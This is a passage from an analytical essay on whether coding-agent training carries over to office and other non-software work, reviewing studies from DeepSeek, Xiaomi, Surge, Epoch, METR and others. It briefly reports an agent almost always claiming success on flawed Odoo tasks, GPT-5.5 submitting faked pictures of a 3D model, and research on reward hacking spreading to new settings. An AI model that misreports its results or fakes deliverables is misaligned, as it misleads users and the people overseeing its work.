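But the model trained on 16,000 tokens also kept going when it should have stopped. On the website task, it succeeded in 5 attempts, while the model trained on 8,000 tokens succeeded in all 8. In its failed attempts, it often produced a working script, noticed a minor formatting issue, and then either corrected it repeatedly or broke the script. On a task using the text editor Vim, it averaged 23 turns, compared with 13 for the other model, and succeeded less often.

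With eight attempts at each task, a difference of one or two successes could easily be chance, and a larger model might behave differently. But the researchers found a way to keep much of the benefit of long examples. They trained the model first on 8,000-token pieces, then on only the longer trajectories whose later parts it could already predict fairly well. This used three quarters of the longer trajectories and raised successful attempts from 110 to 126.

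### Agents that build training environments

Reinforcement learning requires environments in which a model can practise. For software, building one means installing a project's packages and getting its tests to run, which is the work that DeployBench measures. The Chinese company DeepSeek used an agent running on its V3.2 model to build tens of thousands of working environments. It accepted an environment only if the developers' original fix for a bug made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests.

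This is a second way in which coding agents contributed to the development of general ones, and it doesn't depend on (Transfer). Even if nothing a model learned from software helped it plan a trip, its ability to write and debug programs could still help developers build environments where a model can practise planning trips, though that practice might not carry over to real work.

DeepSeek did exactly this for its V3.2 model. An agent built 1,827 environments for general tasks as follows:

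1. DeepSeek gives the agent a type of task, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox with a shell and a search tool. The agent finds or generates relevant data and stores it in a database.
2. The agent writes a set of tools for the task. For trips, these include functions that list a city's hotels or look up the transport between two cities.
3. It writes a simple task, a program that solves it and a program that checks solutions. The solving program can't read the database directly. It has to use the tools, which ensures that another agent could solve the task with them.
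4. It runs the check on its own solution. If the solution fails, it revises one program or the other until the solution passes.
5. It makes the task harder in stages, updating both programs and adding tools where necessary.
6. DeepSeek trains V3.2 on the results and keeps only the tasks that the model solves at least once in 100 attempts, because it would learn nothing from the others.

This left 4,417 tasks. In one, a user wants a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou that repeats no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. Every place must be in the city where the user is staying that day. On the second day, if the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner must together cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the ticket for the afternoon attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The limits are looser for cheaper hotels.

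Finding such a plan can take a long search, because changing one hotel may rule out the restaurants and the attraction, but checking a plan is easy because the agent has to submit it in a fixed format. Suppose the agent chooses an 850-yuan hotel for the second day, restaurants costing 160 and 170 yuan with ratings of 4.2 and 4.0, and a 130-yuan ticket. A program can look up each item, confirm that the meals total 330 yuan, and reject the plan because the ticket costs too much.

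This gap between solving and checking lets a model create tasks it can't yet do reliably. On a sample of 50 of these tasks, an experimental version of V3.2 succeeded on its first attempt 12% of the time, and GPT-5 62%.

As with other automatic checks, a plan could pass and still be bad, for example because it is exhausting. One agent also writes both the solution and the check, so the same misunderstanding may affect both, and the flawed solution will then pass.

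Faulty checks seem common in such environments. Yao and colleagues had a model review TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 synthetic environments for terminal agents, and it found at least one problem in more than 60% of them, such as a weak check or one that didn't match the task. The model could have missed problems or flagged ones that didn't exist. But when the researchers trained models on fewer than 30% of the environments and added a penalty for repeating fruitless actions, the average gain from reinforcement learning was about twice as large on one benchmark and 30% larger on another.

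## Training experiments: do skills learned on software carry over?

The ideal test of (Transfer) would use three copies of one model. Researchers would train one copy on software and another on something else, with the same number of tasks and attempts, and leave the third unchanged. They would then test all three on the same non-software tasks, such as bookkeeping, and grade the results with checks that someone else had written.

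Suppose the untrained copy completes 40% of the bookkeeping tasks and the software copy completes 46%. If a copy trained on household puzzles also reaches 46%, the gain came from extra practice of any sort. If the puzzle copy reaches only 41%, the software copy learned something from its training that the puzzle copy didn't. The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment several times, because two training runs on the same data can easily end a few points apart.

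The experiments that come closest to this each leave out at least one part of it.

### Two companies with opposite results

The most direct evidence for (Transfer) comes from Xiaomi, in the technical report that describes its pipeline for installing software. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash by reinforcement learning on about 120,000 code environments. Most of the tasks were real GitHub issues, and others came from questions on Stack Overflow and related sites. The model had only three tools: a shell, a text editor and a way to declare that it had finished. Its prompt prescribed no workflow, so it had to learn good habits through training. Xiaomi reports that the model improved at coding, other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning, and concludes that training as an agent develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities".

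*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports almost the opposite. Reinforcement learning on code and search alone did not improve performance on any of three tool-use benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on synthetic general tasks alone, such as planning the trip from Hangzhou, improved performance on all three substantially. In one of the benchmarks, Tau2Bench, the agent serves the customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. In the other two, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, it works through ready-made tools connected by the Model Context Protocol.

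Neither company ran a controlled comparison of software with other training:

| | Xiaomi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Software training | About 120,000 code environments | Code and search environments together |
| Baseline | The same model before reinforcement learning | A newer model before reinforcement learning |
| Training on something else | None | 4,417 synthetic general tasks, given to the newer model |
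| Tests | Other agent tasks, mathematics, reasoning | Three tool-use benchmarks |
| Reported effect of the software training | Improvement | No improvement |

Xiaomi compared the trained model with the version it started from, which is the right baseline, but did not train another copy on different tasks for comparison. Reinforcement learning on any long task might have made the model more persistent or more careful. The starting model had also already learned from millions of examples of conversation, reasoning, coding and agent work, so training on code may have made existing skills more reliable without teaching the model anything new about, say, customer service.

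DeepSeek did compare code-and-search training with other training, but the models had different starting points. The model trained on code and search was V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025. The researchers compared it with the starting version of the newer V3.2, which had already been trained to imitate examples from specialist models, including a specialist in general agent tasks. If that gave the newer model a head start over the one from which V3.2-Exp began, the comparison could hide a real gain from the code and search training. Because the training mixed code with search, the comparison also can't show what code would have done alone.

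The two results may not conflict. Fixing bugs could make a model better at mathematics without giving it practice at applying an airline's refund rules in a conversation with a customer. The amount of training may also matter. DeepSeek's final V3.2 used about 24,700 tasks from software repositories, a fifth of Xiaomi's number. If V3.2-Exp used a similar number, that may have been too few for the benefit to carry over to other kinds of work. Commercial interest isn't a reason to favor either result, because each supports the method its company was presenting, which was large-scale training on code at Xiaomi and synthetic tasks at DeepSeek.

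Neither company went on to rely on code to teach everything else. Xiaomi also built about 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general ones, trained separate specialists in coding, search and tool use, and had the final model learn from all of them. It lists the best available teacher for each of a dozen benchmarks. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two tests of knowledge and reasoning, that teacher was the starting model. This is a little surprising if training on code had improved general reasoning by much, although Xiaomi may never have considered its coding specialist as a teacher for those subjects.

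### From office work to software

Researchers at Surge AI, which sells training data, tested the reverse by training a model on office work, and found that it became better at software engineering. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) and *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) both describe this same model, so they count as one piece of evidence.

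The office tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web research and files, and a successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 turns of tool use. In one example, an agent reviews a company's software subscriptions and recommends which contracts to renew. It has to find the contracts, collect usage figures for each product, convert monthly and annual prices to the same period, and notice that a cheap, rarely used product supports something important. A program then checks the final files against a list of criteria.

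The training had two stages:

1. A stronger model, Kimi K2.6, attempted the 363 training tasks. The researchers kept 3,000 trajectories that scored above 0.9 and trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, to imitate them. Without this step the model succeeded too rarely to learn much from its own attempts.
2. The model then practised the same 363 tasks by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each. Its reward was mostly the share of criteria that an attempt met.

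None of the tasks asked for changes to a software project. These are the scores before and after training:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks | Office work like the training tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| Tau2Bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
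| SWE-Bench Pro | Problems in real software projects | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult shell tasks | 44.9% | 47.7% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model solved about 42 more of the 731 problems than the original did. It solved 77 that the original had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. That split is too lopsided to be luck in the test, but it could still be luck in the training, because the researchers trained the model only once at this scale.

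The trained model also worked differently. On SWE-Bench Pro, it ran a project's tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%. It reread less and added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. Ritchie and colleagues paired some of these changes with similar ones in office work. In a library task, the original model read only part of a spreadsheet, saved 44 books to a file, inspected that file and declared the job complete. The trained model compared two views of the full catalogue before relying on it. In a software task that moved some functions, the original model confirmed that the new functions existed, while the trained model searched for code that still called the old ones. In both tasks, the original model checked its own output, while the trained model checked what the user needed. The researchers chose these examples from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they don't show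 how common the change was.

These gains may not all be transfer from office work. The first paper describes the training as documents, spreadsheets, planning and similar work, but the second adds that the tasks also covered terminals and the shell, so some of the improvement in software may have come from practice with tools that programmers use. Mehta and colleagues also reused some of Toolathlon's tools in the training tasks, so Toolathlon is a less independent test than the two software benchmarks.

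The model first copied a stronger agent, Kimi K2.6, and then practised on its own, but the researchers did not measure the two stages separately. This further complicates the comparison, because Kimi may have learned to check its work from software tasks and passed that habit on to the model while filling in spreadsheets. If so, some of the "office" training was indirectly software training.

The program also rewarded effort. When an attempt met fewer than half the criteria, the program could raise its reward to as much as 0.40 if the model had made at least six tool calls, used several different tools and finished normally. An attempt that met one criterion in ten could earn 0.40 instead of 0.10. A model trained this way might do better elsewhere partly because it gives up less easily, which would be useful but is a much simpler lesson than how to form goals or verify results. The researchers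 didn't train a copy of the model without this rule for comparison.

They also had no copy trained on an equal amount of software. Surge's separate study of training on programming tasks reported results on coding benchmarks, so it doesn't test (Transfer), which would require testing software-trained models on office work.

Even with these reservations, the experiment is some evidence against the view that code is uniquely good training for agents. It suggests that office work and software development draw on some of the same skills, as (Transfer) requires, but also that a developer could have started with office work.

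### How far practice carries within software

If practising one software task doesn't help a model with another, it probably won't help with non-software work such as processing invoices. *HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills carry over between software tasks by training a coding model, Qwen2.5Coder-32B, to imitate successful trajectories. The paper compared how well several collections of training tasks prepared the model for three kinds of software work.

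| Training collection | Fixing reported bugs | Writing tests | Building a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym (bug fixing) | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| R2E-Gym (bug fixing) | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith (bug fixing) | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Hybrid-Gym (four other tasks) | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

Training on each of the three bug-fixing collections made the model much better at fixing bugs, but two of them also made it worse at writing tests, a very similar task.

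Hybrid-Gym's four tasks are to find a function from a description, find the code responsible for a reported problem, find everything a given function calls, and write the missing body of a function. For the first three, the agent leaves a comment in the right place instead of changing how the program works. None of the tasks involves fixing bugs, writing tests or building libraries, yet the model trained on them improved at all three. The collections differ in size and in which model supplied the trajectories, so the table doesn't compare them on equal terms, but these differences don't easily explain the drops in test writing.

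Xie and colleagues then varied the training to find out what made it carry over. They measured the effect on 50 of the easier bug-fixing problems, so small differences mean little, but some were large:

- When the agent described its plan in a message and no longer edited a file, most of the benefit disappeared. The model had to practise the form of action that the later task required.
- Single-file programming puzzles did not help much with whole projects, even when the researchers placed each puzzle inside a dummy project and gave the agent the same tools. The puzzles offered nothing to explore.
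- With the number of examples held equal, the longest quarter of the trajectories taught the model much more than the shortest quarter.
- Five hundred examples from 500 projects worked better than 500 from seven. Training on the same projects that appeared in the test brought no extra benefit.

A coding puzzle with the right tools can therefore be worse practice than a task that requires a longer search through a project, even if that task changes only a comment. This is evidence against the idea that code itself makes the skills carry over. It is encouraging for some office tasks, since an agent looking for one clause in a folder of contracts must also explore before it acts. But if the type of action matters this much, an agent that practises only by editing files may not learn to fill in a web form.

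The source of the examples also matters. When the researchers used trajectories from OpenAI's o3-mini, the trained model stopped calling tools. In those trajectories, o3-mini often wrote its reasoning in one turn and called a tool in the next, and the trained model learned to produce only the reasoning. The trajectories became useful after the researchers merged the neighbouring turns. Someone who tested only the original version might have concluded that the skill doesn't transfer, when the problem was the formatting.

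General terminal work seems to be a short step from software projects. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt tasks from old trajectories in software projects and had a strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, solve them again. They then trained the smaller Qwen3.5-27B to imitate about 10,300 of these solutions. Its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 47.0% to 50.0%, with a similar gain in each of two harnesses. The gain is modest, and the benchmark is close to the training tasks, because software engineering is its largest category and all its tasks are done in a shell.

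Their other experiments show that the source of the demonstrations can affect scores more than the subject does. The researchers trained one copy of the model on about 35,800 trajectories from terminal work, and another on the same number of new solutions that Qwen3.7-Max wrote for tasks recovered from those trajectories. The original trajectories lowered the average score to 36.7%, and the new solutions raised it to 52.1%. That 15-point gap is five times the gain from the software tasks. Any study that compares software with other work therefore has to use equally good demonstrations for both, or it may measure the quality of the demonstrations instead of the effect of the subject.

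### Which kinds of practice generalise

Two studies with small models come much closer to the design of the ideal test. Each trained copies of one model on different environments and tested every copy on the environments it had not seen. Neither included software engineering, so they don't directly show whether coding skills carry over, but they do show what normally happens when an agent is trained on one kind of task and tested on another.

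In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five environments: online shopping, question answering with a search engine, a household game, a crafting game and a simple grid world. Reinforcement learning improved their larger model by 15 to 65 points in the environment where it was trained. The average gain in the other four was 3.4 points for that model and 3.3 for their smaller one.

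The averages hide large differences. Practice at answering questions with a search engine raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the model learned to search for the important details instead of pasting in the whole request. Practice at shopping raised its question-answering score only from 31.2 to 33.3. Transfer in one direction therefore doesn't guarantee transfer in the other, so Surge's improvement in software supports (Transfer) less strongly than it first appears to.

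Training in one environment can also make a model worse in another. After a model practised in the grid world, its shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and according to Xi and colleagues, the model came to depend on that list. Ivanov and colleagues suspected that training on software could create a similar dependence on error messages. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the grid-world result makes it more plausible.

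In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a Meta study, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found even less transfer. They used four environments: online shopping, a household game, a simulated science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In the experiments that covered all four, every copy of the model got worse at every environment it had not practised in, so "generalising better" in this study mostly means getting worse by a smaller amount.

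Both groups used the same shopping and household environments but got opposite results. After practising the household game, Xi and colleagues' larger model improved at shopping from 28.6 to 34.3, while Liu and colleagues' model fell from 38.3 to 30.5. The groups used different starting models and somewhat different training. Their opposite results make the disagreement between Xiaomi and DeepSeek much less surprising. Whether coding skills carry over to other tasks may vary from model to model.

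Liu and colleagues asked what the less damaging environments had in common. The two best, Sokoban and the science laboratory, both give the agent a lot of text at each step and require long plans. Shopping has plenty of text but needs shorter plans, and the household game, which was the worst environment to train on, has about half as much text. Realism doesn't explain the results, because Sokoban is much less like ordinary life than the household game.

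Four environments are very few for a theory with two factors. The measure of planning is also crude, because the researchers counted every failed attempt as the full 50 steps, so an environment could count as "long" just because the model kept failing. The evidence on text is better because they changed the text deliberately, adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as the colour of a wall, without changing the task. In all six comparisons, the model trained with these distractions did better overall in unfamiliar environments, by 6% to 43% of its previous score. The researchers didn't try to lengthen the plans in the same way.

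If this explanation is right, software should be good training because a large project is full of irrelevant text and fixing it can take many steps. But a neglected inbox has the same properties. A realistic office simulator with short messages and few steps might be worse training than a cluttered, artificial one.

More varied training data also seems to help. Wu and colleagues doubled a collection of about 17,600 training examples in three ways. Adding new environments raised the Terminal-Bench score from 53.2% to 56.0%, while adding a second task or a second solution in each existing environment raised it by less than a point. Scores varied by about three points between repeated tests, so this is suggestive at best. It agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding about using more projects, and with Surge's finding that further passes over the same 363 tasks made its model worse.

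What a model learned before reinforcement learning also matters. Liu and colleagues gave one version of their model a warm-up in which it imitated trajectories from three of the four environments. When both versions later trained on shopping tasks, the household score fell by 58% without the warm-up and by 22% with it. On Sokoban, which the warm-up left out, the version without the warm-up held steady, while the version with it lost 36%. Imitation seems to protect the skills it covers but leave others vulnerable to loss in later training. Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Surge all used imitation before reinforcement learning, so the examples they included could have determined which skills later seemed to transfer from code.

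### Code in pretraining

The idea that training on code improves other skills is older than coding agents. It came from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Researchers noticed that models often seemed to reason better when that text included a lot of code. In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the company Cohere tested this by pretraining small models with different amounts of code. Adding code improved the models' reasoning in ordinary language by up to about 8% and helped somewhat with general knowledge.

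Because this was a controlled experiment, it was better designed than most of the later work on agents. But the models only read code and answered questions. They didn't run commands, repair a failed installation or decide when to stop, so the result can't show that practice at these tasks carries over to office work.

Developers have long acted on this idea. Xiaomi increased the share of code late in pretraining, partly to strengthen logical reasoning, and included the histories of real projects with their reported problems and fixes. As a result, capable models that weren't trained on a lot of code are now hard to find. The model Surge trained on office tasks already knew how to program. Perhaps the office tasks taught it to use that knowledge more carefully, and would have helped far less if the model had never been trained on code.

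### Code itself, or long tasks with checks?

On balance, the evidence suggests that skills carry over because of long, varied tasks with reliable checks rather than anything specific to code. Surge's model improved at software without practising software engineering. DeepSeek's model got better at using tools by training on synthetic general tasks, after training on code and search had apparently not produced that improvement. Within software, short coding puzzles were poor preparation for larger projects, but searching a project and leaving a comment was good preparation. Xiaomi's result fits both explanations equally well, because its code environments were also numerous, varied and checkable, and the company tried nothing else for comparison.

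Long, checkable tasks probably do not all teach skills that carry over. The games that Xi and colleagues used were checkable, but training on them added only a few points on other tasks. Practice seems to carry over best when the new task calls for similar actions and habits, such as exploring before editing or checking the result that the user cares about. Code may therefore have an advantage for agents that do office work through a shell, since they use the same commands in both settings. That advantage would be smaller for agents that work mainly by clicking through websites.

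The case against code is also far from secure, because it depends heavily on one training run by a company with an interest in the result and on a DeepSeek comparison that used two different models. Surge could run a single experiment that might overturn it. It would train one copy of its model on office tasks and another on the same number of programming tasks, use the same teacher for both, and test each on Toolathlon and the held-out office work. If the programming copy came close to the office copy, that would be the kind of evidence (Transfer) currently lacks. If the programming copy did better, there would be good reason to think that code is especially useful for training.

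Until somebody does this, the simplest explanation for software's importance in training is that it provides so many tasks. Surge's experiment used 363 office tasks for training, while Xiaomi had about 120,000 code environments, more than 300 times as many. A company that wanted long tasks with automatic checks could get huge numbers of them from software, whether or not they were the best tasks for training. This supports (Ease) more than (Transfer), and software's advantage may not last, since Xiaomi was already using 50,000 synthetic general tasks alongside the code.

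## Trials of coding agents on work outside software

Several groups have given agents work from other trades and graded the results. Training experiments try to find out where an agent's skills came from, while these trials check whether its work is correct, which is what a company that wants an agent to process its orders needs to know. The trials can't establish (Transfer), but the agents' mistakes give some idea of which skills carried over from software and which did not.

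### A simulated company in Odoo

Ivanov and colleagues noticed that existing benchmarks tended to test either complicated coding or business knowledge, but not both. Benchmarks built from GitHub issues require hardly any knowledge of business, while those that require an agent to follow an airline's rules use a deliberately simple database. To test both skills together, they built a fictional company in Odoo, a program that keeps a business's sales, stock, manufacturing, purchasing and staff records in one database. They filled it with products, suppliers, prices, parts lists and delivery times.

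The agent's only tool was a shell. It also had a login for the database and short examples of five kinds of Odoo record, but no manual, so it had to work out the rest by querying the system.

Each of the 20 scenarios combined an instruction with a rulebook. In one, TechStart Solutions wants 40 ergonomic chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and DesignHub Agency wants 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The agent can use chairs from stock or have more made. It must keep a gross margin of at least 25%, spend as little as possible on supplies, and not raise the list price.

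Both budgets come to $300 a chair, so a chair sold at that price can cost the company no more than $225. Suppose 40 chairs are in stock and making more takes eight days. The stock then has to go to TechStart, because only DesignHub can wait. If the agent serves DesignHub first, 30 of TechStart's chairs will be a day late, and Odoo will probably record the plan without a warning.

After each attempt, a verifier compared the final database with a rubric. It checked whether the agent had met every constraint, found the cheapest plan, followed the rulebook, and linked related records, such as a purchase order and the sale it was for.

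Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios, which included entering orders for one or two customers, choosing the cheapest supplier and issuing invoices. The scores come from a rubric, so 80% doesn't mean that the agent completed 80% of the tasks without a mistake. The agent could operate a business system that nobody had explained to it, using a shell and no purpose-built tools.

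The researchers then raised the difficulty until a scenario involved at least five decisions and five constraints. At medium difficulty, the agent's plans were workable but cost more than necessary. On the hardest scenarios, it broke the constraints and linked its records less carefully. GPT-5's plans were as good as Sonnet's or better, but it made more mistakes in its requests to Odoo and scored lower throughout. Operating the software was therefore still an obstacle for GPT-5, separate from understanding the business.

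The study is small, and both models date from 2025. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that many of the harder scenarios were hard for people too unless they used a computer to work out the allocation, and they give no human scores. The trial is therefore better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail or whether an employee would have done better.

### Mistakes that produced no error message

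In one scenario the agent had to order only from American suppliers. Odoo's supplier records include a country code, but the agent ignored it and wrote a filter that accepted any supplier with "American", "Northern", "Catalyst" or one of several other words in its name. This filter would accept a Canadian firm called Northern Timber and reject an Ohio firm called Smith & Sons. In the case of the misfiled rent, the fact the agent needed may not have been anywhere in the folder, but here it was in the supplier record and the agent failed to look there.

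Another task was to write off some LED boards with condensation damage. The agent assumed that water-damaged boards must be in a fridge, searched Odoo for a location with that name and found nothing. It concluded that somebody had already thrown the boards away, but they were in the warehouse with the other boards. The query was valid code, and an empty result isn't an error. An agent that questioned its assumption would have searched for the boards instead of the fridge.

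Agents also failed to follow some rules. One rulebook required employees' days off to be consecutive, but the agent split them up. In some of the harder purchasing tasks, the agent looked up the profit margins and delivery times correctly but then ignored the rules about them.

The last failure made the other three worse. Whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong, the agent almost always reported success.

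Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback the agent received. Odoo rejects a misspelt field name at once, but it accepts an order from a supplier in the wrong country. The agent therefore gets plenty of feedback on mistakes in its code but almost none on mistakes in its business decisions. This explanation seems right, and it would apply to any worker in the same position.

Their further suggestion, that training on code teaches agents to treat a script that runs as a finished task, is harder to support from this trial. They cite a 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit easy flaws in their rewards went on to exploit flaws in new settings. But an agent that filters suppliers by name and believes it has succeeded may simply be mistaken rather than gaming a reward. Testing the suggestion would require training one copy of a model on software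 and another on business tasks whose checks cover the rulebook. If both copies declared success too early in Odoo, the lack of feedback would be enough to explain it.

### Freelance projects

Odoo's verifier could look up the result in a database, but most paid work can't be checked this way. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that relies on human judges instead. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the benchmark, it contains 240 real projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in 23 fields including 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files. The judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

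The best score has risen very quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Projects done acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Later update | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Although a client would still turn down nearly three projects in five, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the figure a large and important gain and argues that it is enough by itself to show the model can do work previously impossible for AI.

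Better models account for much of the rise, but the harness improved too. In the July round, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, compared the work with the brief point by point and sent the work back for changes until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. This supplies some of the feedback that was missing in Odoo, where the agent got no signal that it had broken a rule. The evaluators believed that this loop turned extra spending into better work. They allowed Fable 5 $150 a project and the other models $50, because Fable's tokens cost more. Freelancers had earned an average of about $600 a project.

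The July score was also slightly uncertain because American export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and GPT-5.5 (6.3%).

The November results suggest that coding skill doesn't explain much of the difference between the top models on other work. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports scores on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Opus 5.5 at its maximum effort setting scored almost the same as Fable 5.2 at high effort. On the freelance projects, Fable 5.2 at high effort scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 about 21%. Unless Opus ran at a much lower setting there, two models that are nearly equal at coding can differ widely on other work. One possible reason is vision,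 which Anthropic lists among Fable 5.2's improvements. An agent that writes good code still won't fix an off-centre logo if it can't see the problem.

This kind of work is hard to check. The evaluators tried replacing the human judges with AI judges calibrated on older models. According to 新智元, the AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of its work, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model and examining its geometry. A developer who used such judges to reward an agent in training would risk teaching it to fake pictures. Software tests have gaps too, but they don't depend on a judge who can inspect a 3D model.

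### Office work and whole working days

Much office work lacks the clear brief that freelance projects come with. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. In February, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of the job to AI, which failed every task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger attempt in October, with tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They graded each result by the standard they would apply to an employee.

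The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the result of every task. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

The agents did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. When Fable 5.1 had to design a chart in Epoch's style, it had many samples to follow but included so much information that the chart was hard to read. This is the most useful comparison of software with other work in these trials because one employer applied the same standard to both.

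Epoch's average somewhat understates what the models can do, because the researchers removed a basic chart-making task, which Epoch now partly automates, once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. A test that drops the tasks models have mastered will always make them look unready. Still, the next generation did not meet Epoch's standard for employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met it, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

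Results on simulated work are better, at least for the best models. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on a test in which agents work through a nine-hour day, following an organisation's rules as their responsibilities change. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped rules within a single Odoo task, so keeping to them for most of a simulated day is a big improvement. But only a few expensive models have improved this much, and a user who picks a cheaper agent may still get something like the 2025 behaviour.

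Personal assistants need to do many smaller jobs across different programs. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. It reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop benchmark, and took about 40 minutes a task in simulated timings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These tasks are much closer to a personal agent's work than fixing bugs is, but failing more than a quarter of them would be a high failure rate for an unsupervised agent.

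The ranking of models also depends on how their work is graded. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 meets the written requirements more often, but Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead when judges compare the two models' work directly, by 1,800 points to 1,785. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of the comparisons, so the two are practically level. Mowshowitz prefers Opus 5.5 for editing.

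### How far software was ahead

Percentages from different benchmarks can't show whether agents were ahead in software compared with other work, because each benchmark's designer decides how hard to make it. Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 51.4% on a test of business automation, but these similar scores don't mean it is equally good at both, and a common unit would help in comparing them.

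METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a professional an hour, however quickly the agent itself works.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this measure to nine existing benchmarks. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR inferred the horizon by assuming that the odds of failure grow about 1.8-fold each time task length doubles, the average on its own software tasks. For example, an agent that solves 40% of a set of two-minute tasks fails 1.5 times for every success. Under this assumption, it should succeed half the time on tasks of about 75 seconds.

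That example is close to the real situation in 2025. Epoch AI notes that people solved about 73% of the original OSWorld tasks, taking a median of 112 seconds, while the best agents solved little more than 40%. METR estimated that agents' time horizons ranged from 50 to over 200 minutes for software and reasoning tasks, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer visually.

Both were growing at similar rates. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, which take just under two years at four months each. If the rates stay equal, the lag will remain about two years and the ratio will remain 50-fold, even as agents improve at both.

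So software had much longer horizons than clicking through desktop programs, but its horizons were in the same range as those for competition mathematics and science questions. This fits the view that AI progressed fastest where answers were easy to check, but it doesn't suggest that software was special among such subjects.

Part of the gap came from how agents controlled the computer. OSWorld had found that 75% of the failures it examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubted that this was the whole explanation, because agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying text. Still, Bechard and colleagues' results suggest that by 2026 operating a computer through its screen no longer held the strongest models back much on short business tasks.

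METR considers its comparison rough. For many of the benchmarks, human completion times were estimated rather than measured, and OSWorld was the only one of its kind with a short horizon. Benchmark tasks also take few resources to run and score, which makes them easier to train for than real work. Self-driving cars, the only example from outside benchmarks, improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

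In the more recent *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across the economy, and acknowledges that its own tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also compares an agent to a new hire or outside contractor, who lacks an experienced employee's background knowledge. An agent with an eight-hour horizon could therefore still fail at a five-minute job that depends on knowing that a $900 payment is rent.

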